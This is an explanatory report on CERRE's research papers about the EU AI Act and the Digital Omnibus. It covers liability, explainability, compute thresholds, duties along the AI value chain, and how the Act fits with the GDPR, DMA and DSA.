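# CERRE's reports on the EU AI Act: recommendations, funders and reception

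## CERRE, the AI Act and the reports CERRE has written about it

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) is a not-for-profit think tank that opened in Brussels in 2010. It publishes research on the regulation of energy, transport, technology, media and telecoms, and its members are companies, regulators and university research centres. According to CERRE, all members have an equal part in identifying research priorities, but only the management and an academic council decide what goes into a publication.

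About 35 affiliated academics do most of the writing, and CERRE's *Impact & Figures* page lists them with their universities. Five people matter most for the work on AI. Alexandre de Streel, professor of European law at Namur, directs the digital research programme. He previously worked for the European Commission and for a Belgian deputy prime minister, and chaired an expert group that advised the Commission on online platforms. Daniel Schnurr holds a chair in machine learning at Regensburg. Pierre Larouche teaches at the University of Montréal and Marco Bassini at Tilburg. Zach Meyers is CERRE's director of research and the person newspapers quote most often.

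### The AI Act and its timetable

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels. The Act bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems. The third level requires disclosure: people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled. The Act places little or no obligation on everything else, which is most AI.

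The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or if it serves a use that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or scoring credit. The provider, the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, check the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system meets the rules before selling it. The deployer, the firm or authority that uses the system in its work, has fewer duties, chiefly to follow the instructions and keep competent people in charge.

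The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament added one during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). GPAI providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the provider of such a model must also address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act therefore covers the capabilities of models as well as the uses of AI. If a firm builds a hiring tool on another company's model, the firm is responsible for the tool under the rules on uses, while the model's maker is responsible for the model under the GPAI chapter.

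Enforcement is divided in roughly the same way. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, supervises GPAI providers. National authorities supervise most AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans apply |
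| 2 August 2025 | GPAI duties apply, without fines for GPAI providers |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| 7 May 2026 | Provisional deal on the Omnibus on AI |
| 27 July 2026 | Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against GPAI providers begins; most transparency duties apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban applies (sexual deepfakes and child abuse material) |
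| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products |

The dates in the last two rows are later than in the original law because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the harmonised technical standards, which providers can most easily use to prove compliance. The Commission responded with the Digital Omnibus, a pair of proposals, one amending the AI Act and the other amending the GDPR and further digital laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the legislators split off the AI proposal and hurried it through because the high-risk duties would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026.

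They made it with six days to spare. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release. The Council gave its own approval later that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported, and the result is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. (The Parliament's research service dates the adoption to 29 May, which cannot be right for a text the plenary voted on in June.)

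Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, called the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and said they only gave Brussels more time. This is about right for a company that sells hiring software, whose core duties are the same but start later. The Omnibus changes more for machine builders, because it takes machinery out of the full high-risk regime. It also narrows the notion of a "safety component", so software that only assists users or optimises performance no longer counts automatically. The AI Office gains supervision over certain systems that GPAI providers build themselves, and over AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of the missing high-risk standards. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the other standards are late again.

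The other Omnibus proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) release announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. Negotiations with Parliament were still to come. Parliament also has much to settle internally. The privacy group noyb reviewed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking* (2026).

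### Two papers from the drafting years

CERRE's academics were writing about AI rules before the Commission proposed the AI Act. *Explaining the Black Box* (de Streel, Bibal and colleagues, 2020) examines what a firm must provide when European law obliges it to explain an automated decision. Four researchers wrote it in February 2020, the month of the Commission's White Paper on AI, for a CERRE event that Facebook, Microsoft, Vodafone and the British regulator Ofcom supported.

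Lawyers and computer scientists use the word differently. In machine learning, an interpretable model is one that a person can follow directly, such as a simple formula or a decision tree. Nobody can follow a black-box model this way, so engineers have to approximate it with a simpler model or visualise its behaviour. The law has no single definition. Under the GDPR, a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Data protection authorities tell firms in their guidance to disclose the "rationale behind" a decision or the "criteria relied on". De Streel and colleagues point out that these are technically different and call for different solutions, though a lawyer may read them as the same thing.

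To sort this out they rank explanation duties on four levels. Take someone whom a bank has refused a mortgage:

1. The bank names the main factors and their relative weight, say income and the size of the loan against the value of the house. EU consumer law already asks this of online marketplaces that rank offers.
2. The bank names every factor it used.
3. The bank explains how the factors combined to produce the refusal.
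4. The bank opens up the whole model. The nearest existing duty is in financial law, where supervisors can demand information about a firm's algorithmic trading systems.

Most models, including black boxes, can meet the first level, but only some interpretable models can meet the fourth. The trade-off between accuracy and explainability therefore arises mainly at the top of the scale, and a legislator who picks a level also decides, perhaps without noticing, which kinds of model firms may use. This is the most useful point in the paper, though the technical demonstration is in a companion journal article. The scale also suits models with nameable inputs, such as credit scores, much better than language models, whose input is free text.

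De Streel and colleagues wanted the existing rules clarified with computer scientists and industry before new ones were adopted, and they wanted any duty to be proportionate to the effect of the decision. The final AI Act did add a duty in Article 86, which entitles people affected by certain high-risk decisions to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This seems closer to the bottom of the four-level scale than to the top.

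The second paper, *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2021), was much longer and dealt with who pays when AI injures someone. It came out in March 2021 with support from Vodafone and Google. Normally in Europe a victim has to prove fault, damage and a causal link between them. Some rules help the victim by presuming fault. Others impose strict liability, where fault does not matter, as the EU's Product Liability Directive does for producers of defective goods. In October 2020 the European Parliament had asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk autonomous AI, and for operators of other AI systems to be presumed at fault.

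Buiten and colleagues approached this as an economic problem, in which liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. With AI, it is often hard to identify who that is. An accident may be avoidable only if the software maker, the data supplier and the user all take care. When a court cannot tell whose failure caused the accident, each has a reason to take too little care.

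They based liability on control. A self-driving car shifts control from its user to its producer, so the producer should bear more of the liability. They recommended that the Product Liability Directive cover software, take account of products that change through updates, and require less proof from victims. They also wanted to redefine what counts as a defect. An autonomous car might miss a white truck against a bright sky, which any human driver would see, and still crash less often than people do. Courts should therefore look at the failure rate of the whole fleet, since a single error proves little. They acknowledged in a footnote that, under this test, courts could end up treating every algorithm on the market as defective except the safest one.

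Buiten and colleagues rejected the simpler rule that producers pay for any harm their AI causes. They expected that producers would respond by no longer selling anything as fully autonomous and by writing long manuals that hand the monitoring back to the user. They argued that operators should stay liable too, mostly for fault in things they control, such as supervision and updates. They considered treating operators like parents, employers or keepers of animals, but found that none of the comparisons quite works. Strict liability usually applies to things that are unusually dangerous, whereas AI is often meant to make things safer, though the strength of that argument depends on the product's safety record.

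They disagreed with Parliament on scope and harmonisation, doubting that the EU needed one liability regime for all high-risk AI. They argued that it would be hard to distinguish ordinary from autonomous systems, and that a list of risky technologies would ignore the context of use, which sector laws already address. They preferred to harmonise only where EU safety rules already exist and leave the rest to member states, which could then experiment and keep their legal systems coherent. They said the added value of a general regime may be limited "if sector-specific regulation is adequate". Their argument depends heavily on that condition. Their three case studies, self-driving cars, software that supports clinical decisions and robot vacuum cleaners, are all close to existing product law. Hiring and credit scoring have no comparable safety regime, and many of the uses on the AI Act's high-risk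 list are of that kind.

A month later the Commission proposed the AI Act, with a list of high-risk uses across sectors. In *CERRE Academic Co-Director widely quoted on Commission's AI proposal*, De Streel (2021) saw a difficult balance between protection and innovation. He told the news agency AFP that the framework was fairly open and "everything will depend on how it is interpreted". That prediction has held up well five years later, with most of the standards still missing.

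In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation but did not include strict liability. This was close to what Buiten and colleagues had suggested, except that it applied across sectors. The proposal never became law, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw it because it foresaw no agreement. The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which governs producers' liability. It expressly covers software and allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link when proof is excessively difficult. An expert group set up by the Commission had asked for software to be covered before CERRE did, so its inclusion is poor evidence of CERRE's influence. Operators' liability remains mostly under national law, roughly as Buiten and colleagues wanted, but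 more because of the deadlock over the AI Liability Directive than because lawmakers were persuaded.

### The reports of 2025 and 2026

With the Act in force, CERRE's academics turned to how it should work in practice and how it fits with other EU laws. Besides the 2025 papers on applying the Act, CERRE's *Publications* list and its *Tech, Media, and Telecommunications* page include these:

- 21 January 2025: *Navigating the Revolution*, on inclusive AI, three weeks before the Paris AI Action Summit.
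- 25 February 2026: *DMA Regulatory Interplays*, on the Digital Markets Act and its neighbours.
- 9 April 2026: *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*.
- 27 May 2026: *AI Governance and Geopolitics*.
- 3 June 2026: *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook*, on the substance of the digital laws and the institutions behind them.
- 18 June 2026: *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI*, while the GDPR amendments were under negotiation.
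- 22 June 2026: *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, six days after Parliament voted to postpone those rules.
- 16 July 2026: *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, on AI that acts on a consumer's behalf.

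## What CERRE recommends for applying the AI Act, and who disagrees

CERRE's academics published papers on applying the Act in February 2025, November 2025 and June 2026. They think the Act mostly states principles, and that what firms have to do will depend on guidance, standards and contracts. They usually want these to be flexible. Flexibility suits a fast-moving technology, but it may also suit large suppliers that would like others to carry the responsibility.

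### Standards, supervisors and accuracy

CERRE's *AI Act Implementation Forum* (2025) consists of a legal paper by Larouche and a technical one by Schnurr. Larouche reads the Act as co-regulation, in which the law sets a goal, such as managing a system's risks, and each firm works out how to reach it for its own product, in dialogue with the authorities. He calls this "responsible innovation" and wants a clear account of what it requires of firms and authorities.

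Co-regulation gives industry a large part in defining compliance, since firms help to write both the technical standards and the codes of practice. Larouche therefore wants the Commission to assess these documents properly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) only partly meets this recommendation. The Commission must still assess the codes for GPAI providers and publish its assessment, but it can no longer approve a code through an implementing act, which involves a vote by the member states. The lawmakers reasoned that codes have little legal effect.

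Larouche also expected enforcement to split by sector and asked for stronger coordination across borders. The warning about sectors has held up well, although the Omnibus has since centralised some enforcement. It gives the AI Office exclusive power over systems that GPAI providers build themselves, except in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, the courts and parts of finance. The AI Office will therefore supervise a large model developer's hiring tool, while a national authority supervises a similar tool from an independent vendor. The Omnibus also moves machinery to its own sector law and requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where other product laws can displace particular duties in the Act.

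Schnurr's paper deals with two requirements for high-risk systems that the Act leaves vague. One is transparency towards deployers, which he divides into three kinds of information: what the system is and can do, what could go wrong and how badly, and how far people can interpret its output. An employer using a hiring tool would want to know which jobs the vendor tested it on, how often it rejects good applicants, and why it ranked one person above another.

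The other is accuracy, which must be "appropriate". Schnurr would compare a system with human accuracy on the same task and with the technical state of the art. This works for reading X-rays, where later tests show who was right, but less well for hiring, because an employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, and recruiters' past choices may be biased. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche later acknowledged in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) that the accuracy rule seems to assume a right answer to measure against.

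The Omnibus kept the wording on accuracy but changed the rules on monitoring AI systems after sale, a topic Schnurr had also stressed. The Commission was due to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

### Value-chain neutrality

The November 2025 paper by Meyers and colleagues starts from technological neutrality, on the grounds that the law should treat products that do the same job alike, that it should not need rewriting whenever technology changes, and that the state should not pick winners. It then applies this principle to how firms divide up the work.

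Their best example comes from telephony. In 2002 the EU defined a communications service as one that mainly conveys signals over a network. The wording looked neutral, but it fit only companies that both sold calls and carried the signals. Skype did the same job as a telephone company but ran on other firms' networks, so it fell outside the definition and escaped some of the duties. Operators complained for years until the EU changed the definition.

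The AI Act assumes a chain with three layers. One firm provides a model, another builds a system on it, and a deployer uses the system. Lawmakers added the model layer partly to stop an argument that followed ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. System builders said they could not answer for flaws in somebody else's model, and model makers said they could not answer for uses they did not control. Meyers and colleagues point to three developments that the resulting chain does not fit:

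- Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model may come close to the large one on many tasks and inherit some of its risks, at a fraction of the computing cost.
- Many firms now obtain models through platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Model Garden or Hugging Face. The Act defines a "distributor" as a firm that makes AI systems available, which does not clearly cover a platform offering models. Yet these platforms could quickly warn everyone who uses a faulty model.
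- An agent, meaning an AI system that plans and acts through other software, can move from one task to another. The rules that apply to it may change as it does so. Much of the risk also depends on the permissions a deployer grants, while the Act places most duties on providers.

They conclude that the law should also be neutral between value chains, unless a goal such as accountability justifies a preference. They accept that one firm should carry the main responsibility before a product goes on sale, because otherwise several firms would repeat the same checks. After the sale, they want every firm in the chain to make sure the others have the information needed to prevent or repair harm.

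Under the AI Act, the maker of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the authorities, but has no specific duty to warn other firms that build on the model. Makers of smaller GPAI models have no specific incident duties. If a flaw in a model leads one hiring tool to discriminate against older applicants, the vendors of other tools built on it may therefore never hear about it.

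The wider principle is less convincing. If every firm is responsible for informing every other, each can blame a failure on another firm, which is what lawmakers were trying to prevent. Meyers and colleagues themselves observe that a firm with primary responsibility has a strong incentive to make its partners cooperate. They also note that the Act's monitoring provisions set no consequences for a firm that withholds information. Without such consequences, their principle would depend almost entirely on firms' goodwill.

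The paper makes five recommendations, and the law has since moved on most of them:

1. Lawmakers should set general principles for cooperation and avoid prescribing every role. The European Parliament and Council kept the roles and made one of the cooperation duties more detailed.
2. The AI Office should give guidance on general-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT, after observing how well contracts, market incentives and existing duties control their risks. The main change so far is the AI Office's new role as a supervisor of some of these systems. Waiting for evidence avoids bad rules, but some of that evidence will consist of people harmed.
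3. Industry should build institutions for sharing information about incidents, as aviation and cybersecurity have done. The Omnibus tells providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision to report serious incidents to it, and the Office informs a national authority. That does not create a channel between developers.
4. The AI Office should clarify what suppliers owe to the makers of high-risk systems, so that suppliers do not refuse to serve them. The Omnibus rewrote the relevant article, and Schnurr returned to the question in June 2026.
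5. The AI Office should reconsider computing thresholds as a proxy for risk. The Omnibus did not touch the 10^25 line.

### Training compute as a measure of risk

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, by the number of tokens, the pieces of text it learns from, and then by six. The six is roughly the number of operations that each parameter needs for each token. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

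6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below 10^25, so the Act does not presume that the model poses systemic risk. The same model trained on 24 trillion tokens would reach about 1.01 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold, but nothing suggests that it would suddenly become dangerous there. The formula covers only the main training run. The Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so the legal total would be somewhat higher.

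Compute therefore measures how much work went into a model, which is related to what the model can do but not the same. Meyers and colleagues think the relationship is weakening as developers gain more from distillation, better data and reinforcement learning. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that a firm distils from its own larger model counts as part of the original, but one distilled by an outside firm does not. Two small models with similar abilities could therefore be subject to different duties, depending on who made them.

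The case for the threshold is stronger than this suggests. In a 2024 paper that Meyers and colleagues cite, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. Developers can measure it early, outsiders can verify it, and more compute has so far generally meant more capability. More capable models can do more damage in the wrong hands and tend to attract more users. Heim and Koessler accept that the filter would become less useful if more compute no longer meant more capability.

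Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a more neutral measure that is harder to game. It is a reasonable second criterion but a poor replacement, because nobody can count a model's users before its release, when testing would be most useful, or reliably count them afterwards if people download the model and run it themselves. A model with only a handful of users could also help to plan a serious cyberattack.

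The two sides disagree less than it seems. Meyers and colleagues grant that the threshold helped get the system started, and they expect direct evaluations of models to replace it as the AI Office gains experience. The Act already lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The sensible course is to keep 10^25 as an early warning and use that power when a smaller model performs like a large one.

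The Commission also uses compute to decide when a firm that modifies someone else's GPAI model becomes the provider of a new one. The usual test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, that would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or training on another 5 trillion tokens. Hardly any company adapting a model for recruitment would use nearly that much. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* describes the thresholds as relatively high and reports that the Commission expects few modifiers to become providers. This spares small firms much paperwork, but the objection to compute is strongest here, because a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

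### When a changed system becomes a new one

The Act has no such number for AI systems, as opposed to models. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) presents two papers by Schnurr on the problems this causes. One covers when a change to a system should create new duties, and the other covers what suppliers must tell the firms that build on their products. Two of his examples, combined, show how the rules work for a hiring tool.

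A software vendor licenses a general-purpose chat system built on a large developer's model and instructs it to read CVs and return a ranked shortlist. The vendor has not altered the model, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system because it has given the chat system a new purpose, recruitment. Like other providers of hiring tools, it must then carry out its own assessment of the tool against the Act's requirements. The assessment covers ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

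A retailer buys the tool. Its HR department later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers this likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of what is legally a new system and would have to assess it afresh. He finds these changes harder to classify:

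- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the tool on the past year's applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through the vendor's own settings.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

A change is substantial under the Act if the original assessment did not foresee it and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a vendor's original assessment anticipates annual retraining and explains the limits, the retraining probably creates no new duties. Schnurr calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice. This also weakens the test, because a vendor that assesses its own tool has an incentive to foresee as many changes as possible.

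Schnurr wants the AI Office to publish criteria and lists of examples for what counts as a substantial modification, as EU authorities have done for software in medical devices. New functions that add risk, or marked changes in accuracy, bias or robustness, would suggest a substantial modification. Routine updates would normally not count, because firms might otherwise stop improving their products to avoid another assessment. He also suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a large change, though he worries about the cost. That check deserves more weight than he gives it, because after five rounds of retraining, a hiring tool may treat applicants quite differently from the version the vendor assessed, even if no single round made much difference.

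An AI system's purpose can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the retailer gives all its staff a general AI assistant, and HR employees begin using it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates. The assistant is eventually helping to select people for jobs, but there is no original assessment to compare this use with. A strict rule would turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems, while a loose one would let them do with a general assistant what the law regulates in a specialised tool. Schnurr asks for guidance based on how much the AI contributes to the decision, which is the right criterion, though an employer may find it hard to judge that contribution honestly.

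He is also right that looking at one system at a time can miss a danger. In his hospital example, a vendor recalibrates software that scores patients' risk before surgery. A separate alarm on the ward uses those scores to decide when to alert staff. The update improves the scores, but the alarm may now perform worse even though nobody has modified it.

According to Lexgo's *AI Act reloaded*, the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. When Schnurr wrote in June, the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. The Omnibus makes those guidelines more important, because a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk regime until its design changes significantly. Lexgo points out that the threshold for a "significant change" still needs defining, and the Act's recitals treat the phrase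 as equivalent in substance to substantial modification. A narrow definition of substantial modification would therefore also let vendors keep old tools outside the regime for longer.

### What suppliers must tell the firms that build on their products

The vendor of the hiring tool cannot meet its duties alone, because the company that trained the model has some of the information it needs. The vendor may have no contract with that company, because it bought access from the maker of the chat system. Article 25(4) of the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a component, but it does not specify what happens further up the supply chain.

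In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) proposes that information should pass between companies that already have contracts with each other. The vendor would ask the maker of the chat system, which would ask the model developer and pass on the answer. A separate agreement with every supplier quickly becomes impractical. An agent may use an outside web service for a single request, and the owner of that service may not know that it is contributing to a hiring decision.

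How a supplier discloses something would depend on how sensitive it is. For the hiring tool, this might look as follows:

| Form of disclosure | Example |
|---|---|
| Public | The model's purpose, main functions and version |
| Confidential, to the vendor | Test results and differences in performance between groups |
| To a regulator or trusted third party | Where the training data came from, or security weaknesses |

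Suppliers would tell vendors about updates and newly discovered risks without being asked, and vendors could request anything else they need. To prevent speculative requests, Schnurr would limit them to information necessary for a specific legal duty, and vendors could get more when the component has more influence on the system's risks. He admits that the Act gives no separate legal basis for suppliers to send information to a regulator instead of the vendor. Doing so also leaves the vendor responsible for a tool it cannot fully examine.

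Schnurr's most contestable proposal would limit these duties to suppliers that have a direct contract with the vendor concerning the high-risk system, and would let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms. A supplier could not rely on such a clause if it knew about the use and had accepted it, for instance by advertising its product to recruiters. He argues that rules meant for a few sensitive uses should not spread to every firm that sells software or data.

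Unequal bargaining power makes this difficult. A large model developer can put "not for high-risk use" in its standard terms and keep selling to thousands of customers without examining them. A small vendor can hardly negotiate different terms, and it may struggle to prove what the developer knew. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, academics whom Schnurr cites, write of an "accountability horizon" beyond which a firm cannot see the rest of its supply chain. Schnurr takes this as a reason to share more information, but it is also a reason not to rely on contracts alone, since each firm would depend on its neighbour's willingness to ask. GPAI providers must give documentation to firms that build their models into systems, which reduces the problem, but providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

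Lawmakers have tended to favour stronger duties. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement among parliamentary officials to extend cooperation duties to GPAI model providers and make breaches punishable. In the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council added AI models by name to the supplies that Article 25(4) covers. They also specified that when another firm turns a provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, warn of known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. Schnurr also asked for this kind of detail, but his papers came out after Parliament's vote.

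An original provider can avoid that last set of duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25(4) has no such opt-out, and its only exception is for open-source components other than GPAI models. The lawmakers rewrote both provisions together and put the opt-out in only one, so the AI Office would have trouble reading Schnurr's version into Article 25(4). The Office can still publish the voluntary model contracts he recommends, which would help small vendors most if they set out what a supplier should disclose by default.

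## How CERRE would fit the AI Act with the GDPR, the DMA and the DSA

From December 2027, the AI Act will require the vendor of a hiring tool to check for bias, such as whether the tool rejects applicants from ethnic minorities more often than others with similar CVs. To do this, the vendor has to know, or at least estimate, the applicants' ethnicity. But the GDPR treats ethnic origin as a special category of data, like health or religion, and bans its use unless an exception applies.

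The original AI Act contained an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus on AI replaced it with a wider one, Article 4a, in July 2026. A retailer that uses the tool can now run the test too, and so can the maker of an AI system that is not high-risk. The test must be strictly necessary, and the firm must restrict access to the data, delete it afterwards and show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. The firm still needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal bases for using personal data.

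If a professional network such as LinkedIn offers the tool, two more laws apply. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the biggest platform companies, or "gatekeepers", combine personal data from different services. One test for bias can therefore involve four laws and several authorities. CERRE's academics have written at length about the GDPR and the DMA, but much less about how the AI Act fits with the DSA.

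### Training AI under the GDPR

In *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI*, Bassini and Firullo (2026) start from the premise that privacy and AI innovation are often compatible. Bias testing, for example, serves both applicants, who want a fair tool, and the vendor, who wants an accurate one. They cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial facial recognition made far more errors on darker-skinned women, who were under-represented in the training data. Interests diverge when a firm uses data for purposes that people neither expect nor benefit from. Bassini and Firullo think regulators have relied on consent in both situations, although most people click "accept all" on a cookie banner within seconds.

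The premise works less well for training in general, because the people who supply the data and the people who benefit are often different. Someone whose old forum posts help train a chatbot gets no better service than someone who never posted anything, but the model may repeat their posts.

Their economic argument is that the GDPR's costs are largely fixed and so burden small firms most. One study they cite found about 26% fewer technology investment deals per month in the EU after the GDPR took effect, and another found that European technology firms' profits fell by about 2.1%. They accept that the GDPR is only one of several reasons for weak investment. Some of their evidence on costs comes from a report that Firullo co-wrote for Amazon. The argument about small firms is still plausible, since a start-up needs much of the same legal advice as a large company and has less revenue to pay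 for it.

The other Omnibus proposal, which is not yet law, would amend the GDPR itself. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gave their joint opinion on it in February 2026. They and CERRE's authors agree more often than one might expect:

| Proposed change | EDPB and EDPS | Bassini and Firullo |
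|---|---|---|
| Data is personal only for a firm that can identify the person | Reject | Reject; issue guidance instead |
| "Legitimate interest" can justify AI training | Unnecessary | Keep, with clearer wording |
| Firms can refuse "abusive" requests for access to data | Tie this to abusive intent | Protect requests that serve other rights |
| Cookie rules for personal data move into the GDPR | Avoid splitting the rules between two laws | Support, with more exemptions |
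| Browsers send users' privacy choices to websites | Support and extend | Study the effects first |

Bassini and Firullo see three gains in the two Omnibus proposals: the legitimate-interest rule, the exception for bias testing and the transfer of the cookie rules. The bias exception is the most solid, and it is already law. Lawmakers had settled its wording before the CERRE report came out, and the data protection authorities influenced it more than CERRE did. The Commission had proposed a looser standard of necessity, the authorities objected, and the final wording is "strictly necessary". The exception makes the vendor's bias testing lawful, but the vendor still needs the data, and many applicants may prefer not to disclose their ethnicity to a company that is about to rank them.

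Article 88c, the legitimate-interest rule, adds little legal certainty because the French data protection authority and the EDPB already accept legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. A firm that relies on this basis does not need consent, but it must have a lawful and clearly defined interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. Bassini and Firullo write in their summary that Article 88c "removes significant legal uncertainty", but in their detailed analysis they conclude, more convincingly, that it "contributes only marginally to legal certainty".

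They also find faults in the drafting. The rule applies "where appropriate", which might add a new condition, and it covers the "operation" of AI, a term that EU digital law does not define. It would also let member states require consent, which could matter most because a developer that trains one model for the whole EU might have to follow the strictest national law.

Their most original suggestion for connecting the AI Act with the GDPR is that compliance with the AI Act should help define what people can reasonably expect, which is part of the GDPR's legitimate-interest test. This would give developers something concrete to check, but the argument is partly circular. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, whom they cite, observes that people do not typically expect firms to train AI on their online data. A developer's good technical documentation will change few people's expectations about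 this.

Another amendment covers sensitive data that gets into training sets by accident, for instance when a developer copies large parts of the web. The developer would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any it finds. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's output instead. Bassini and Firullo support this because they consider it technically realistic, though they expect large developers to comply more easily. The hiring vendor could not use this exception, because it would be using the ethnicity data deliberately.

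The cookie rules have less to do with AI. Bassini and Firullo like the GDPR's more flexible approach and want further exemptions from consent, for example for detecting fraud or limiting how often someone sees an advert. They oppose a proposed six-month ban on asking for consent again after a user has refused, since a service may change in the meantime. But repeated requests are a large part of what annoys users about cookie consent.

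### Where the GDPR proposals go wrong

Suppose the vendor replaces applicants' names with codes and sends the file to an outside developer. Under the Commission's proposed definition, the file could be personal data for the vendor but not for the developer, if the developer had no realistic way to identify anyone. The Commission said this codified a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice, but the data protection authorities replied that it went beyond the judgment and would change the scope of a fundamental right. Bassini and Firullo add that every firm in a supply chain would have to make its own assessment, which would be easier for large firms. In June they treated the amendment as dead, which was slightly premature, but the member states have since decided to keep the current definition.

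The Omnibus does not address how to delete someone's data from a trained model, which may be the hardest question. Deleting a record before training costs almost nothing. After training, the record's influence is spread across the model's parameters, and removing it reliably may require retraining, which can cost millions of dollars for the largest models. A developer can filter the output instead, but the data stays in the model and an attacker may still extract it. The EDPB said in 2024 that developers cannot assume a trained model is anonymous, so the GDPR will often still apply.

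Bassini and Firullo would keep retraining as a last resort and focus on the training data. They compare output filters to the removal of search results, which the Court accepted as a form of erasure in its 2014 Google Spain ruling. The comparison is limited because Google stopped linking to pages that other people had published, whereas an AI developer that only filters output keeps the information inside its own product. Focusing on training data is sensible for future models but does little for people whose data is already in an existing model.

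A rejected applicant may care more about the right of access, one of the few ways to find out how a hiring tool used their data. The Commission would let firms refuse a request if someone abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Consumer organisations, noyb and several academics object, partly because journalists and workers use access requests to investigate and challenge what firms do.

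Bassini and Firullo call these concerns partly overstated, because the Commission's examples are about people who provoke a refusal so that they can claim compensation, or who ask for a benefit in return for withdrawing a request. But in their economic analysis they argue that the change would prevent little abuse, since firms can already refuse excessive requests, and might deter the most valuable requests. They also cite noyb's figure that firms do not properly answer 83.5% of requests. noyb campaigns on this subject, so the figure calls for some caution, but even half that rate would suggest that firms do not need more grounds for refusal.

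CERRE's authors and the data protection authorities disagree most about browser signals. Under the proposed Article 88b, users could set their preferences once and most websites would have to respect them. The authorities consider this the most effective tool available against cookie fatigue and want to remove the exemption for media companies. Bassini and Firullo object that people cannot give specific and informed consent to a website they have not yet seen. They also worry that the few companies that control the browser market would gain power over sites that depend on advertising.

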